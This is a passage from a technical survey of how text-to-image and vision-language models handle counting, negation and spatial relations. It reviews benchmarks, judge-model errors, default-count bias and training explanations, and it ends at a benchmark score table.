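The rule was generous, because a generator that is right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). GPT-4o satisfied all five prompts on the first try, but failed a harder one that required a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven with a key in its mouth. Alexander thinks real understanding is pattern-matching at a greater depth, and that such failures are a matter of degree.

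In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but does not accept that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. He gave GPT-4o a new prompt for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He predicts that such counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

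BLIP3-o's results on PosEval support the worry that success on a well-known test may not transfer. However, GPT-Image-2 scored 68% on Gu and colleagues' new prompts that gave directions from the viewer's perspective, so memorising prompts can't explain all the progress.

Another reply is that the errors are concentrated in unusual arrangements. If a model can draw a mouse chasing a boy, it can assign the role of chaser to a mouse, so its failure with the cat doesn't come from a general inability to represent roles. Conwell and Ullman would answer that a truly compositional system applies a relation the same way whatever it connects. Both points fit the evidence. The models have learned something about roles, but they can still draw a familiar scene instead of the one requested.

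### The 2025 examples on later models

Marcus's *Image generation* tested Google's Imagen 4 on several old and new prompts in June 2025. The model failed all four attempts at a horse riding an astronaut. By April 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 could draw one. Willison (2026) shared its picture of a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. This is a single picture, and the phrase "a horse riding an astronaut" was famous by then, but the full combination was a new request.

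Imagen 4 also confused the features of coloured blocks in a stack and mislabelled the parts of a bicycle. Binding has improved, but even Nucleus-Image gets more than a quarter of GenEval's simpler two-colour prompts wrong. Labelling errors also persist in practice. Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) covers a mislabelled map from a presentation. The map's watermark indicates that it was made with OpenAI's tools, though possibly not with the newest model.

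Another prompt described a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch on her right, with the time at 3:20. Imagen 4 put the watch on the wrong hand and got the time wrong. GPT-Image 2.5 drew every requested clock time in Cazzaniga's October 2026 test, so the time may no longer be an obstacle for the best models, but telling left from right probably still is. On Gu and colleagues' simplest prompts, GPT-Image-2 was right 75% of the time when directions were given from the viewer's perspective and 51% when they were given from the object's. A prompt will probably work better if it says which side of the picture the watch should be on.

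## Models that read images also report what is usual

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have also learned defaults. When shown a picture of a five-legged dog and asked how many legs it has, many answer "four". If such a model is used to judge generated pictures, defaults can distort both the picture and its score.

### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed five models pictures of familiar things with one detail changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each animal from the side and then added a leg. The researchers kept only pictures in which the change was clear, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. Other pictures showed a shoe logo with a fourth stripe, a flag with an extra star, a chessboard missing one of its starting pieces, or a Sudoku grid with an extra row. The counting questions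 gave no hint of the usual answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17% overall and 2% on animal legs. The overall average is raised by a set of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing is right half the time. The average over the other six kinds of picture is 11%. About 76% of the answers about altered pictures matched the familiar version.

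Poor vision explains only part of this. Vision encoders turn a picture into vectors, and a simple classifier that read those vectors got the number of legs right 95% of the time. The vectors therefore contained the leg count, although the classifier may have relied partly on traces of the editing. Removing the background raised the models' accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of default answers to 35%, so a familiar background seems to prompt the default answer.

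Accuracy rose only marginally when Vo and colleagues asked the models to double-check their answers or to rely only on details in the image. Giving the models examples of other altered animals made no difference, and some models generated responses questioning whether the examples were valid. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on a subset of the questions, but accuracy was lower when the reasoning was longer still. The later models GPT-5 and Grok-4 showed the same bias.

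Two features of the test make the models look somewhat worse than they are. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures were hard to judge quickly. On yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were right for only 25% of altered pictures. But the correct answer was "yes" for every original and "no" for every altered version, so a general tendency to answer "yes" would also produce a low score on the altered pictures.

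The researchers also encountered this tendency in image generation. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four.

### Four-eared rabbits and newer models

A model can give a wrong count because it reports the usual number or because it counts poorly. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made the second cause less likely in *CounterCount* by using mostly small numbers. They had Nano Banana draw an ordinary subject, such as a cat with one tail, and then change the number of one part without changing the rest of the picture. People checked each of the 554 resulting pairs. The models being tested chose from four possible counts, which avoids the tendency to say "yes".

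Twenty-five people looked at each picture for a few seconds, and their majority answer was right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. When a model was wrong about an altered picture, it gave the usual count 77% of the time, compared with about a third if it had picked at random among the three wrong options.

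The newest commercial model with a detailed result, Claude Sonnet 5, had the highest score on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Two smaller open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored higher on the altered pictures (64.6% and 62.1%) than both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. All these models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their scores, though probably not by much. In the four open-weight models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested with reasoning, accuracy rose by 3.8 points on average.

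Warning the models that some images were altered and telling them to count only what was visible added 4.3 points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise, also added 4.3 points. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question had almost no effect. The picture itself therefore seems to prompt the usual answer, and naming the subject adds little.

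Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. When the researchers removed something, as in an animal with three legs instead of four, models gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when the researchers added something. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a model to check a negated prompt, since the check is whether something is missing.

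Tests of models released in late 2026 are broader, but fewer of them use altered objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers 21 visual abilities, including counting. The first eight models tested all failed 461 of its 2,876 items in each of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first outright in 11 abilities. That result shows better perception in general, but not whether the model still reports four legs when there are five. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) does test visible anomalies that conflict with commonsense expectations. It found that models most often answered from expectation instead of from what was visible when the pictures were scientific or mathematical.

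### Questions with "not"

Vision-language models also have trouble with negation in the question. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 models from seven families on negated two-choice questions. Accuracy was much lower than on questions without negation. As model size increased, accuracy first fell and then rose.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, had found the same pattern of better models doing worse in language models that handle only text. To explain it, they proposed that the task combines two skills. The ability to answer the underlying question improves steadily with model size, while the ability to take the negation into account stays poor for a while and then improves quickly.

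A small calculation shows how these produce a U. Suppose a question offers two answers, and adding "not" switches which one is right. Let a be the model's accuracy on the plain question and u the share of questions in which it takes the negation into account. Then

accuracy on the negated question = u × a + (1 − u) × (1 − a)

The second term covers cases where the model ignores "not" and is right only because it gets the plain question wrong. A weak model with a = 0.6 and u = 0.1 scores 42%. A better one with a = 0.9 and the same u scores 18%, because it more often gives the correct answer to the plain question, which is the wrong answer to the negated one. A strong model with a = 0.95 and u = 0.9 scores 86%.

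The models in *NegVQA* date from early 2025 or before, so its curve doesn't show how well current models do. But a larger model is not necessarily a safer judge of negated prompts unless it is already well into the part of the curve where performance improves with size.

### Right once and right every time

Current models are very good at simple questions on average. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured whether the models are also consistent. The researchers wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. Each group started from a question that is easy for people but that at least one of five leading models had answered wrongly at least once in four attempts. One question combines a count with a negation by asking how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several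 companies got it wrong.

The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants of a question. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. These figures overstate how often the models fail on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that had already caused errors. The gap between the two scores is still informative because every group of questions was within these models' ability. They found a right answer in each group when given four attempts.

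The same difficulty applies to judge models, because grading one picture can take several questions. If a judge answers each of five questions correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right for 86% of pictures.

### How the question changes the grade

Elfatairy and colleagues measured judge models' errors directly when they validated the detector-based scoring of NegT2IBench. Eight judge models graded the 600 human-labelled pictures in three ways. They answered one question about the whole prompt, a separate question about each object and statement, or the same separate questions with negated statements phrased negatively. For "a non-wooden bench", the positive question is whether the bench is wooden, to which the right answer is "no", and the negative question is whether it is non-wooden.

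These are the agreements with the majority of annotators for five of the judges, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Judge model | One question for the whole prompt | Separate positive questions | Separate questions, negations put negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.2 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.2 | 69.7 | 54.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.4 | 69.5 | 52.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.3 | 69.0 | 50.2 |
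| VQAScore | 33.6 | 49.9 | 48.6 |

All eight judges agreed less with people when the question contained the negation, by 1.3 to 18.8 points. VQAScore dropped the least, but its agreement was lower to begin with. The picture and the fact in question were the same each time, so the wording alone caused the drop.

Separate questions helped even more than positive wording. With one question for the whole prompt, a judge has to find every requirement, check each one and combine the results in a single "yes" or "no". With separate questions, a program combines the answers, and the researcher can see which requirement failed. The researcher can also turn every negation into a positive question and reverse the answer.

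The detector-based program scored 72.0, higher than every judge except Qwen3-VL-32B. This comparison slightly favours the program, because the researchers set some of its thresholds using 140 of the same 600 pictures. People accepted 79% of the pictures it passed, and it passed 85% of the pictures people accepted.

A judge model's defaults can also bias the grade, in a direction that depends on the question. Suppose the prompt asks for a dog with five legs and the judge is asked how many legs the dog has. If it tends to answer "four", it correctly rejects a picture with four legs but also rejects a correct one with five, so the generator's score is too low. If the question is "Does the dog have five legs?", a tendency to say "yes" lets wrong pictures pass, which makes the score too high.

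### Missed objects

Object detectors don't take questions as input, so wording can't bias their counts, but they do miss objects. These misses are much more likely to make the count wrong for a crowd than for three cups. Suppose a detector finds each object with 98% probability, independently of the others, and never reports one that isn't there. It would count every object in 92% of pictures with four objects, 67% of those with 20 and 36% of those with 50.

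Exact-match accuracy would therefore fall as the number of objects grows, even if the generator never made a mistake. Overlapping objects make real crowds even harder to count, and NumBench's detectors agreed with people far less on its most crowded pictures.

### When the scorer falls behind

A scorer can also become less accurate over time without changing, because newer generators produce images unlike those on which people checked it. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, call this benchmark drift. The original GenEval relies on a detector trained on COCO photographs, and on CLIP to identify colours. Ghosh and colleagues validated it on the generators of 2023.

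To measure the drift, Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures that eight generators had made for GenEval's prompts, with three people judging each picture. These are the results for five of them, in percent correct:

| Generator | GenEval's scorer | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | +3.1 |
| Flux.1 Dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | +10.1 |
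| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | +11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | +17.7 |

The scorer's average scores were nearly right for the two oldest models but far too low for the newest. It also scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image six points below Qwen-Image, while people rated Gemini slightly above Qwen-Image. Papers often report gains of two or three points on GenEval, which are much smaller than this error.

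Some of the scorer's mistakes come from fixed rules. It doesn't allow the boxes around two objects to overlap too much, so it may reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table. It can also misjudge the colour of objects with holes, because it doesn't separate them properly from the background.

In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) took 227 images that GenEval's scorer had failed, all produced by their own image-correction system, and had GPT-5.5 grade them again. It accepted 190, including 35 of the 41 failed counting images. One of those 35 showed three apples where the detector had found two, and another showed four microwaves where it had found three.

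If all 35 reversals are correct, the system's counting score rises from the official 87.2% to about 98%. This estimate assumes about 320 pictures, the total implied by 41 failures at the official rate. However, the auditor was a vision-language model, and it checked only rejected pictures. The audit could therefore raise the score but not lower it. The human study by Kamath and colleagues covers accepted pictures too, and also suggests that official scores are too low.

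When image models could use longer, rewritten prompts, people accepted 94.8% to 96.7% of the pictures from the four strongest, so GenEval can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Current models also find its two-to-four-object counting task easier than their official scores suggest.

### A harder test with separate checks

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten requirements, including counts of up to seven objects of the same kind. People checked each requirement separately. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, meeting 85.3% of the individual requirements but fully satisfying only 35.8% of the prompts. Most of that gap arises because a prompt fails if even one requirement is missed. If each requirement had an independent 85.3% chance of being met, about 38% of the prompts would succeed.

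The separate checks show which kinds of error the models make, which a single score such as 35.8% does not. The four strongest models drew the right objects nearly every time and usually gave them the right attributes, but had much more trouble with counts, positions and actions. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions 60% of the time.

For automatic grading, the researchers propose Soft-TIFA, which asks a judge model one question per requirement and records the probability p that it gives to the right answer. The score for a whole prompt with N requirements is the geometric mean:

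score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Given one picture that people accepted and one that they rejected, Soft-TIFA ranked the accepted one higher 94.5% of the time. VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt, did so 92.4% of the time. Soft-TIFA also lost less accuracy than VQAScore on generators newer than the model used as the judge.

Soft-TIFA is better for comparing generators than for estimating how often one will satisfy a request. If a picture's probabilities of meeting its three requirements are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, it scores 0.62, even though it probably fails the third and a person would give it zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6 on whole prompts, but people accepted only 31.0% of its pictures.

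### Which results hold up

The decline in exact counts also appears when people count the objects instead of detectors or judge models, as they did in the studies by Kajić, Zhao, and Yue and Vance. Yue and Vance's study went up to 30 objects. GenEval 2's human checks confirm that counting is still a weak point at seven objects or fewer, at least when the prompt contains other requirements.

The finding that image generators default to 10:10 is also well supported, even though AI models read most of the dials in Cazzaniga's test. Those models could have exaggerated the problem by reporting 10:10 for a clock that shows 2:35. But they recorded the requested time on every dial from GPT 2.5 Sunburst, so they were able to read those times when a generator drew them.

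The strongest evidence on negation comes from the human check of T2I-NSI, in which people still saw the excluded target in 87% of the pictures from two open-weight models. The success rates of closed models are less certain because they come from a judge model. The judge's errors could easily change GPT-4o's score by several points, but they are unlikely to explain GPT-4o's lead of about 60 points over Qwen-Image.

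Small score differences between generators are much less reliable, especially on the original GenEval, where the scorer's error varies by generator. Human counts are the best way to check them, except in pictures too crowded for people to agree on the number of objects.

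## Data, architecture or training objective: testing the explanations

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why generators get counts, negations and relations wrong. Each makes a prediction that an experiment can test:

- The data explanation starts from the fact that a generator learns what words mean from captioned pictures. Captions often name objects but rarely state a large number, an absence or an unusual relation, so generators follow common kinds of request and miss rare ones. If this is right, a model trained on the same pictures with fuller captions should improve, mainly on the things those captions describe.
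- The architecture explanation holds that counting and negation need discrete steps, such as adding one or ruling something out, while attention only blends continuous values. A generator built on attention can therefore only approximate an exact instruction. If this is right, new captions or new training should make little difference, and all such generators should have similar limits.
- The objective explanation concerns what training rewards. A diffusion model learns to predict noise accurately on average, and developers often tune it further towards pictures that people like. A wrong count costs little in either case. If this is right, rewarding correct pictures directly should help, even if the architecture stays the same.

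### DALL·E 3 after better captions

OpenAI attributed much of DALL·E 3's improvement over DALL·E 2 to more detailed and accurate model-written captions. In *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) tested DALL·E 3 with short prompts about everyday things. The prompts asked for two objects in a physical relation, for "something that is not a" potato or snail, or for one to six objects of the same kind. The 178 respondents, 30 of whom judged a different system, looked at grids of 18 pictures and clicked on the ones that matched the prompt. To stop GPT-4 from rewriting the prompts, the researchers told it to use them as written.

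On average, 45% of respondents agreed that a picture matched a prompt describing a relation, compared with 16.9% for DALL·E 2 on similar prompts. For negated prompts, only 12.3% agreed. For prompts specifying a number, agreement fell from about 75% for one object to 9% for six, with a sharp drop at four. Conwell and colleagues conclude that none of the three kinds of prompt reliably exceeded 50% agreement, although some easy cases did, such as a single object or two objects "near" each other.

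When GPT-4 rewrote the negated prompts, agreement rose to 40.7%. The best rewrite would ask for a different object, such as an apple instead of "not a potato", but GPT-4 did this only about 13% of the time. 71% of the time, it kept the unwanted object in the prompt and suggested alternatives, and DALL·E 3 often drew the unwanted object alongside the alternatives.

These results fit the data explanation fairly well. A detailed caption is likely to describe where things are but unlikely to mention what is missing, so better captions should help with relations more than with negation. However, DALL·E 2 has no matching scores for negation or numbers, and OpenAI changed more than the captions between the two models.

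Conwell and colleagues also tested whether DALL·E 3 does better on common phrases. Its training captions aren't public, so they used word frequencies from Google Books. Because hardly any of the 35 relation prompts appeared there in full, they split prompts such as "a potato under a spoon" into "a potato under" and "under a spoon" and averaged the two frequencies. The correlation with agreement was 0.43, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.63. This is indirect evidence, because books are not captions and a phrase may be common because the scene is ordinary and easy to draw. Fu and colleagues found almost no correlation in a similar analysis with GPT-3. Neither analysis covers negation or exact numbers.

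In a further test, Conwell and colleagues requested up to 96 objects and had 12 object detectors count them. DALL·E 3 drew too many objects when asked for up to about 48. The variance of its counts grew as the average count to the power 1.7, which the researchers describe as far steeper than the human value of 1. But the human value applies to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so the comparable figure for DALL·E 3 is half of 1.7, or 0.85. That is close to Weber's law and to Testolin and colleagues' results. These counts are rough, because the detectors hardly agreed with one another.

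### How often the captions mention something

The broadest evidence that frequency matters comes from Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five public training sets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, 24 of them image generators. The relationship was roughly

performance = a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

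where a and b are constants for a given model and task. If ten times as many examples add 10 points, then adding 30 points takes a thousand times as many. For one CLIP model, the pattern persisted after the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures.

For generators, the concepts were the nouns in the prompts, and the scores measured how attractive a picture was and how well it matched the prompt overall. The study therefore helps explain why a model draws a rare bird badly, but it doesn't test how models handle words like "twelve" or "without". *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of CLIP and other vision-language models depends heavily on how often two concepts appear together in captions, not only on how common each one is.

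Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, studied relations in the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used grammar software to find combinations of subject, verb and object, such as "dog, chase, ball", in about 1.3 billion captions. The model generated one image for each of 769 combinations, including some with the subject and object swapped, and five people rated how well each image matched its combination.

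Among combinations whose reverse never appeared in the captions, each tenfold increase in frequency raised the rating by an estimated 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 26 such combinations that appeared more than 100 times, 18 led to a successful picture. This supports the data explanation, although the frequencies are noisy. When the researchers checked 100 captions in which the software had found a combination, 36 didn't contain one.

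Pictures of combinations that never appeared were usually poor, but the frequency of the reverse made no significant difference. "A ball chasing a dog" seems to fail more because balls are usually the thing acted on, whatever the verb, than because captions mention dogs chasing balls. The results therefore only partly support Malakouti and Kovashka's explanation that a familiar reverse competes with the request. A common reverse did lower the ratings when the requested direction was the more common of the two, but competition should matter most when the reverse is more common.

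### Changing the captions and nothing else

Correlations can't show that captions cause the failures, because common scenes may also be easier to draw. A better test is to train the same model on the same pictures with different captions. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 did this, as *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes. Following the approach of DALL·E 3, they had a vision-language model write new captions, because people tend to describe the main subject and leave out the background and composition. One model learned from the original captions and another from an equal mix of original and new ones. These are their GenEval scores:

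| Task | Original captions (%) | Half new captions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 95.0 | 93.8 |
| Colour of one object | 71.5 | 68.1 |
| Two objects | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| Counting, two to four objects | 33.4 | 41.6 |
| Two objects, each with its own colour | 11.8 | 24.8 |
| Position | 6.5 | 18.0 |

The gains came on tasks that involve more than one object, as the data explanation predicts. Position improved even after accounting for the second model drawing both objects more often. The position score divided by the two-object score rose from 16% with the original captions to 34% with the mix. Most of the counting pictures still failed, and the counting gain is less certain because GenEval's counting score usually comes from only 320 pictures.

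The length of the training captions also affects scores. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same set of pictures but varied the proportions of long and short captions. A model trained only on long captions scored 0.17 out of 1 on GenEval's short prompts. Repeating each prompt 12 times raised the score to 0.49, and using a language model to expand each prompt into a paragraph raised it to 0.73. A model trained only on short captions scored 0.47 on the original prompts and 0.60 on the expanded ones. A model can therefore score low because the prompts don't resemble its training captions, even if it can draw what they describe.

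A vision-language model that captions a picture of a desk is unlikely to mention that there is no lamp. It may also miscount a crowd or report an animal's usual number of legs rather than the number shown, and its errors then become training data. Recaptioning is therefore a good test of the data explanation for positions and small counts, but a poor one for negation and large counts. For negation, the closest equivalent is retraining CLIP on captions that state what is absent, which improved two generators but still left more than half of their pictures wrong.

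### Is attention unsuited to logic?

Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) survey work on negation, counting and spatial relations in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* and argue that the architecture is largely at fault. Attention works in parallel and has no counter, so a model must represent numbers through continuous weights. The model also has no explicit way to represent absence. When an instruction conflicts with what usually appears in pictures, the model tends to produce the usual picture. They conclude that larger models of the same kind will not solve the problem. They also blame evaluation methods that reward plausible pictures, and the training data, in which they estimate that fewer than 2% of samples show more than five objects.

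Vatsa and colleagues further argue that accuracy collapses when a prompt combines several kinds of instruction. They measure this with the ratio

ρ = share of pictures that satisfy everything / product of the separate success rates

If the instructions don't interfere with one another, ρ is 1. Suppose a model succeeds 70% of the time at each of counting, negation and relations. Without interference, it would satisfy all three 34% of the time (0.7³). If it satisfied all three only 20% of the time, ρ would be 0.58. These figures are the survey's hypothetical example.

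ρ varies widely on other benchmarks. On NegT2IBench's prompts with two positive and two negated statements, ρ is 0.60 for FLUX.2 Dev and about 0.95 for HunyuanImage 2.1. On PosEval's three-object prompts, ρ is only 0.20 for BLIP3-o. All three models use attention, so attention does not inevitably cause strong interference. Where ρ is close to 1, most of the collapse is ordinary multiplication of error rates. However, none of these tests combines counting, negation and relations as the survey describes.

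The survey also notes that satisfying arbitrary sets of spatial constraints is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. This does little to explain failures on everyday requests. A short program can find a layout for three apples to the left of a vase almost instantly, and the worst cases would be hard for any architecture.

A more basic objection to the architecture explanation is that language models also use attention, yet they handle "not" and exact numbers in text far better than image generators do in pictures. A defender could reply that a language model writes one token at a time, so it can write "one, two, three" and use that count in what follows, whereas a diffusion model revises the whole picture at once. That is more plausible, but it makes the lack of a running count the cause, not attention itself. Working in sequence is also not enough on its own, since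 GPT-4o's generator is autoregressive and also rarely drew exactly ten objects.

Diffusion models also differ widely from one another. Qwen-Image and Flux.2 Klein, the two that followed numbers up to 25 in Yue and Vance's tests, both use language models as text encoders. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flux.1 Dev, which did not, use CLIP and T5. A language-model encoder may help with numbers, but Qwen-Image still handled negation poorly.

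### Same network, different encoders

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, separated the encoder from the rest of the model. They trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on pictures of two coloured shapes, with captions such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The drawing network and the pictures stayed the same, but the network received the words in one of three forms. It got vectors from T5, a fixed random vector for each word together with the word's position, or the random vectors without positions. These are the percentages of pictures with the right shapes, colours and relation:

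| Form of the words | Familiar wording | With "the" before the second object |
|---|---|---|
| T5 vectors | 80.8 | 49.8 |
| Random vectors with word order | 84.3 | 86.2 |
| Random vectors without word order | 20.7 | 20.7 |

Attention can therefore learn to place two objects correctly, even from random vectors, as long as the input includes word order. The 20.7% is about what we would expect without word order. The model drew the right shapes 86% of the time, gave each shape the right colour in about half of those cases, and arranged the shapes correctly in about half of the correctly coloured images.

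The two successful versions work differently. In the version with random vectors, one attention head attends to the relation word and marks the part of the picture where the first object belongs. A later head then attends to the shape word and draws the object there. Switching off the first head's attention to the relation word cut accuracy on relations from 67% to 33%. T5 mixes information from the whole sentence into every word's vector, so the T5 version gets the relation mostly from the last shape word. Subtracting the part of that word's vector that stood for "lower left" and adding the part for "lower right" moved the object.

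The model is fragile because it reads everything from one word, and an extra "the" changes that word's vector. This may explain why rewording a request sometimes makes the model fail, and it suggests that the connection between encoder and generator is a source of errors. But the experiment covers only two shapes on a grey background, with no counts above two and no negation. It shows that attention can represent relations, but not whether it can learn to count to 25.

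### Rewarding correct pictures

The usual training error depends little on whether a diffusion model uses the number word in a caption. In training, the network receives a real picture mixed with noise and predicts the noise. When a picture captioned "twelve cups" has little noise, all the cups are visible, and the network can predict the noise without using the word "twelve". The word matters mainly at the highest noise levels, where the number of cups is only one of many things the network must infer. Training error can therefore fall while counting gets worse, as happened with Jeong and colleagues' fine-tuned model.

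Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, changed the goal directly. Their method starts from a finished model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and has it draw a group of pictures for each prompt. An object detector scores them. For counting, the reward has the same form as NumBench's score, 1 minus the relative error in the count. The program then compares each picture with the rest of its group:

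advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the prompt specifies four cups and the pictures show 4, 3, 4 and 2. The rewards are 1, 0.75, 1 and 0.5, and the advantages are about 0.9, −0.3, 0.9 and −1.5. Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

The GenEval score rose from 63% to 95% with the same architecture and text encoder, so the original model must have been capable of far more accurate pictures than it usually produced. Because the same detector was used for both the rewards and the test, the model could have learned to make pictures that scored well but were still wrong. Zhao and colleagues' hand counts suggest it did not, since people found the right number in 95% of its pictures of four objects.

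The improvement also extends to unfamiliar objects. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) applied a similar method to a different generator, FUDOKI, training it on 60 of GenEval's 80 object types and testing it on the other 20. On the unseen objects, its counting score rose from 66% to 82% and its position score from 32% to 71%. The model had evidently learned something about small numbers and positions that didn't depend on the objects it was trained on.

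The Flow-GRPO model still nearly always failed when asked for seven or more objects. The training-objective explanation therefore works well for the kinds of request that the reward covers, but it doesn't explain why a model that has become reliable at four objects still fails at seven.

Reward training doesn't isolate the effect of the objective either, because it also exposes the model to many new prompts about counts and positions. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing their method with others, including ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and found that theirs did much better. The additional prompts alone are therefore less likely to explain the gain.

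The claim that tuning for human preference causes miscounts has less support. When Liu and colleagues rewarded pictures that scored highly on a model of human taste, and left out the penalty, the pictures became much less varied. The experiment doesn't show that a preference reward makes counts less accurate. Any reward can also encourage shortcuts, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) warns that image models are especially prone to raising their scores while real quality falls.

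### Why released models can't settle it

Comparing finished products is easier, but they differ in too many ways at once to isolate a cause. Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium have different text encoders, training data and sizes, so Qwen-Image's better results with large numbers could come from any of these. The other system in Conwell and colleagues' study raises the same problem. GPT-4 planned a layout of boxes, and a version of Stable Diffusion filled them in. The system's pictures of relations got 29.4% agreement, compared with 45% for DALL·E 3, but the two systems also used different generators, so planning could still help.

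Zeng and colleagues note that even developers who release a model's parameters often withhold its training data and change several things between versions. In more than 300 experiments, they varied one design choice at a time from a common starting point. Adding a second text encoder improved their model, but much of the benefit apparently came from the extra adapter, a small network that converts an encoder's vectors for the generator, rather than from differences between the encoders. Feeding in the same encoder's output twice helped in a similar way, provided each copy had its own adapter.

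The same experiments showed no general advantage to using language models as encoders. T5Gemma, a newer relative of T5, did better overall than the Qwen3 language models and a recent version of CLIP. But Zeng and colleagues compared the encoders on detailed descriptions and on text within pictures, so the results don't show which encoder handles "twenty-five" or "without" best.

The controlled experiments support a different main cause for each kind of failure. Captions and rewards both have large effects on positions and small counts, so neither can be the whole explanation there. For negation, the shortage of useful captions is the best-supported cause, though better encoders have fixed only part of the problem. Large counts remain the strongest case for an architectural limit, because neither Zhao and colleagues' accurately labelled pictures nor rewards for small numbers produced reliable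 counting. A fairer test would reward correct counts up to 30 and then ask for 40 objects. A model that had learned to count should succeed, unlike one that had learned a separate layout for each number.

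## Planning, code and checking as ways to enforce a request

Better captions and rewards for correct pictures have not made generators reliable at large counts. Developers can also leave the generator unchanged and add steps before or after it. A language model can rewrite the prompt, plan where each object should go, or write a program that draws the scene. A vision-language model can check the finished picture and start another attempt if something is wrong.

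Such steps matter most when a prompt contains several constraints. If a picture meets each of five independent constraints 90% of the time, it meets all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Meeting all five 90% of the time would require meeting each one 98% of the time. If a program guarantees two of the five, the success rate rises from 59% to 73% (0.9³). Real constraints may not be independent, in which case the success rate without the program could be anywhere between 50%, if no picture contained more than one error, and 90%, if all the errors fell in the same pictures.

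### A benchmark of hard prompts

The benchmark *GenOlympiad*, from October 2026, lets readers compare rewriting, coding and plain generation. Its 801 prompts cover nine abilities and average 199 words. One prompt specifies 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131, and another specifies a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun.

Each task has easy questions, such as whether the picture shows many dice, and hard ones, such as whether there are exactly 23. A picture that fails an easy question scores zero. Otherwise, its relaxed score gives partial credit for each hard question it passes, while the strict score counts only pictures that pass them all. For 557 tasks, the judge model Gemini 2.5 Flash first marks the evidence on the picture, such as with a box around each die, and checks that the marks fit. A program then does the counting or measuring. If the marking keeps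 failing, the task doesn't count towards the image model's score.

These are the strict scores for two language models that drew by writing code and for two image generators, one of them with and without rewritten prompts:

| Ability (October 2026) | GPT-6 Astra, code | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
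| Quantity and precision | 40.8 | 31.6 | 24.3 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Latent computation (working out an unstated result) | 58.4 | 53.3 | 55.8 | 38.1 | 6.5 |
| Physical consistency | 25.6 | 27.7 | 25.0 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 26.7 | 28.2 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 18.4 |
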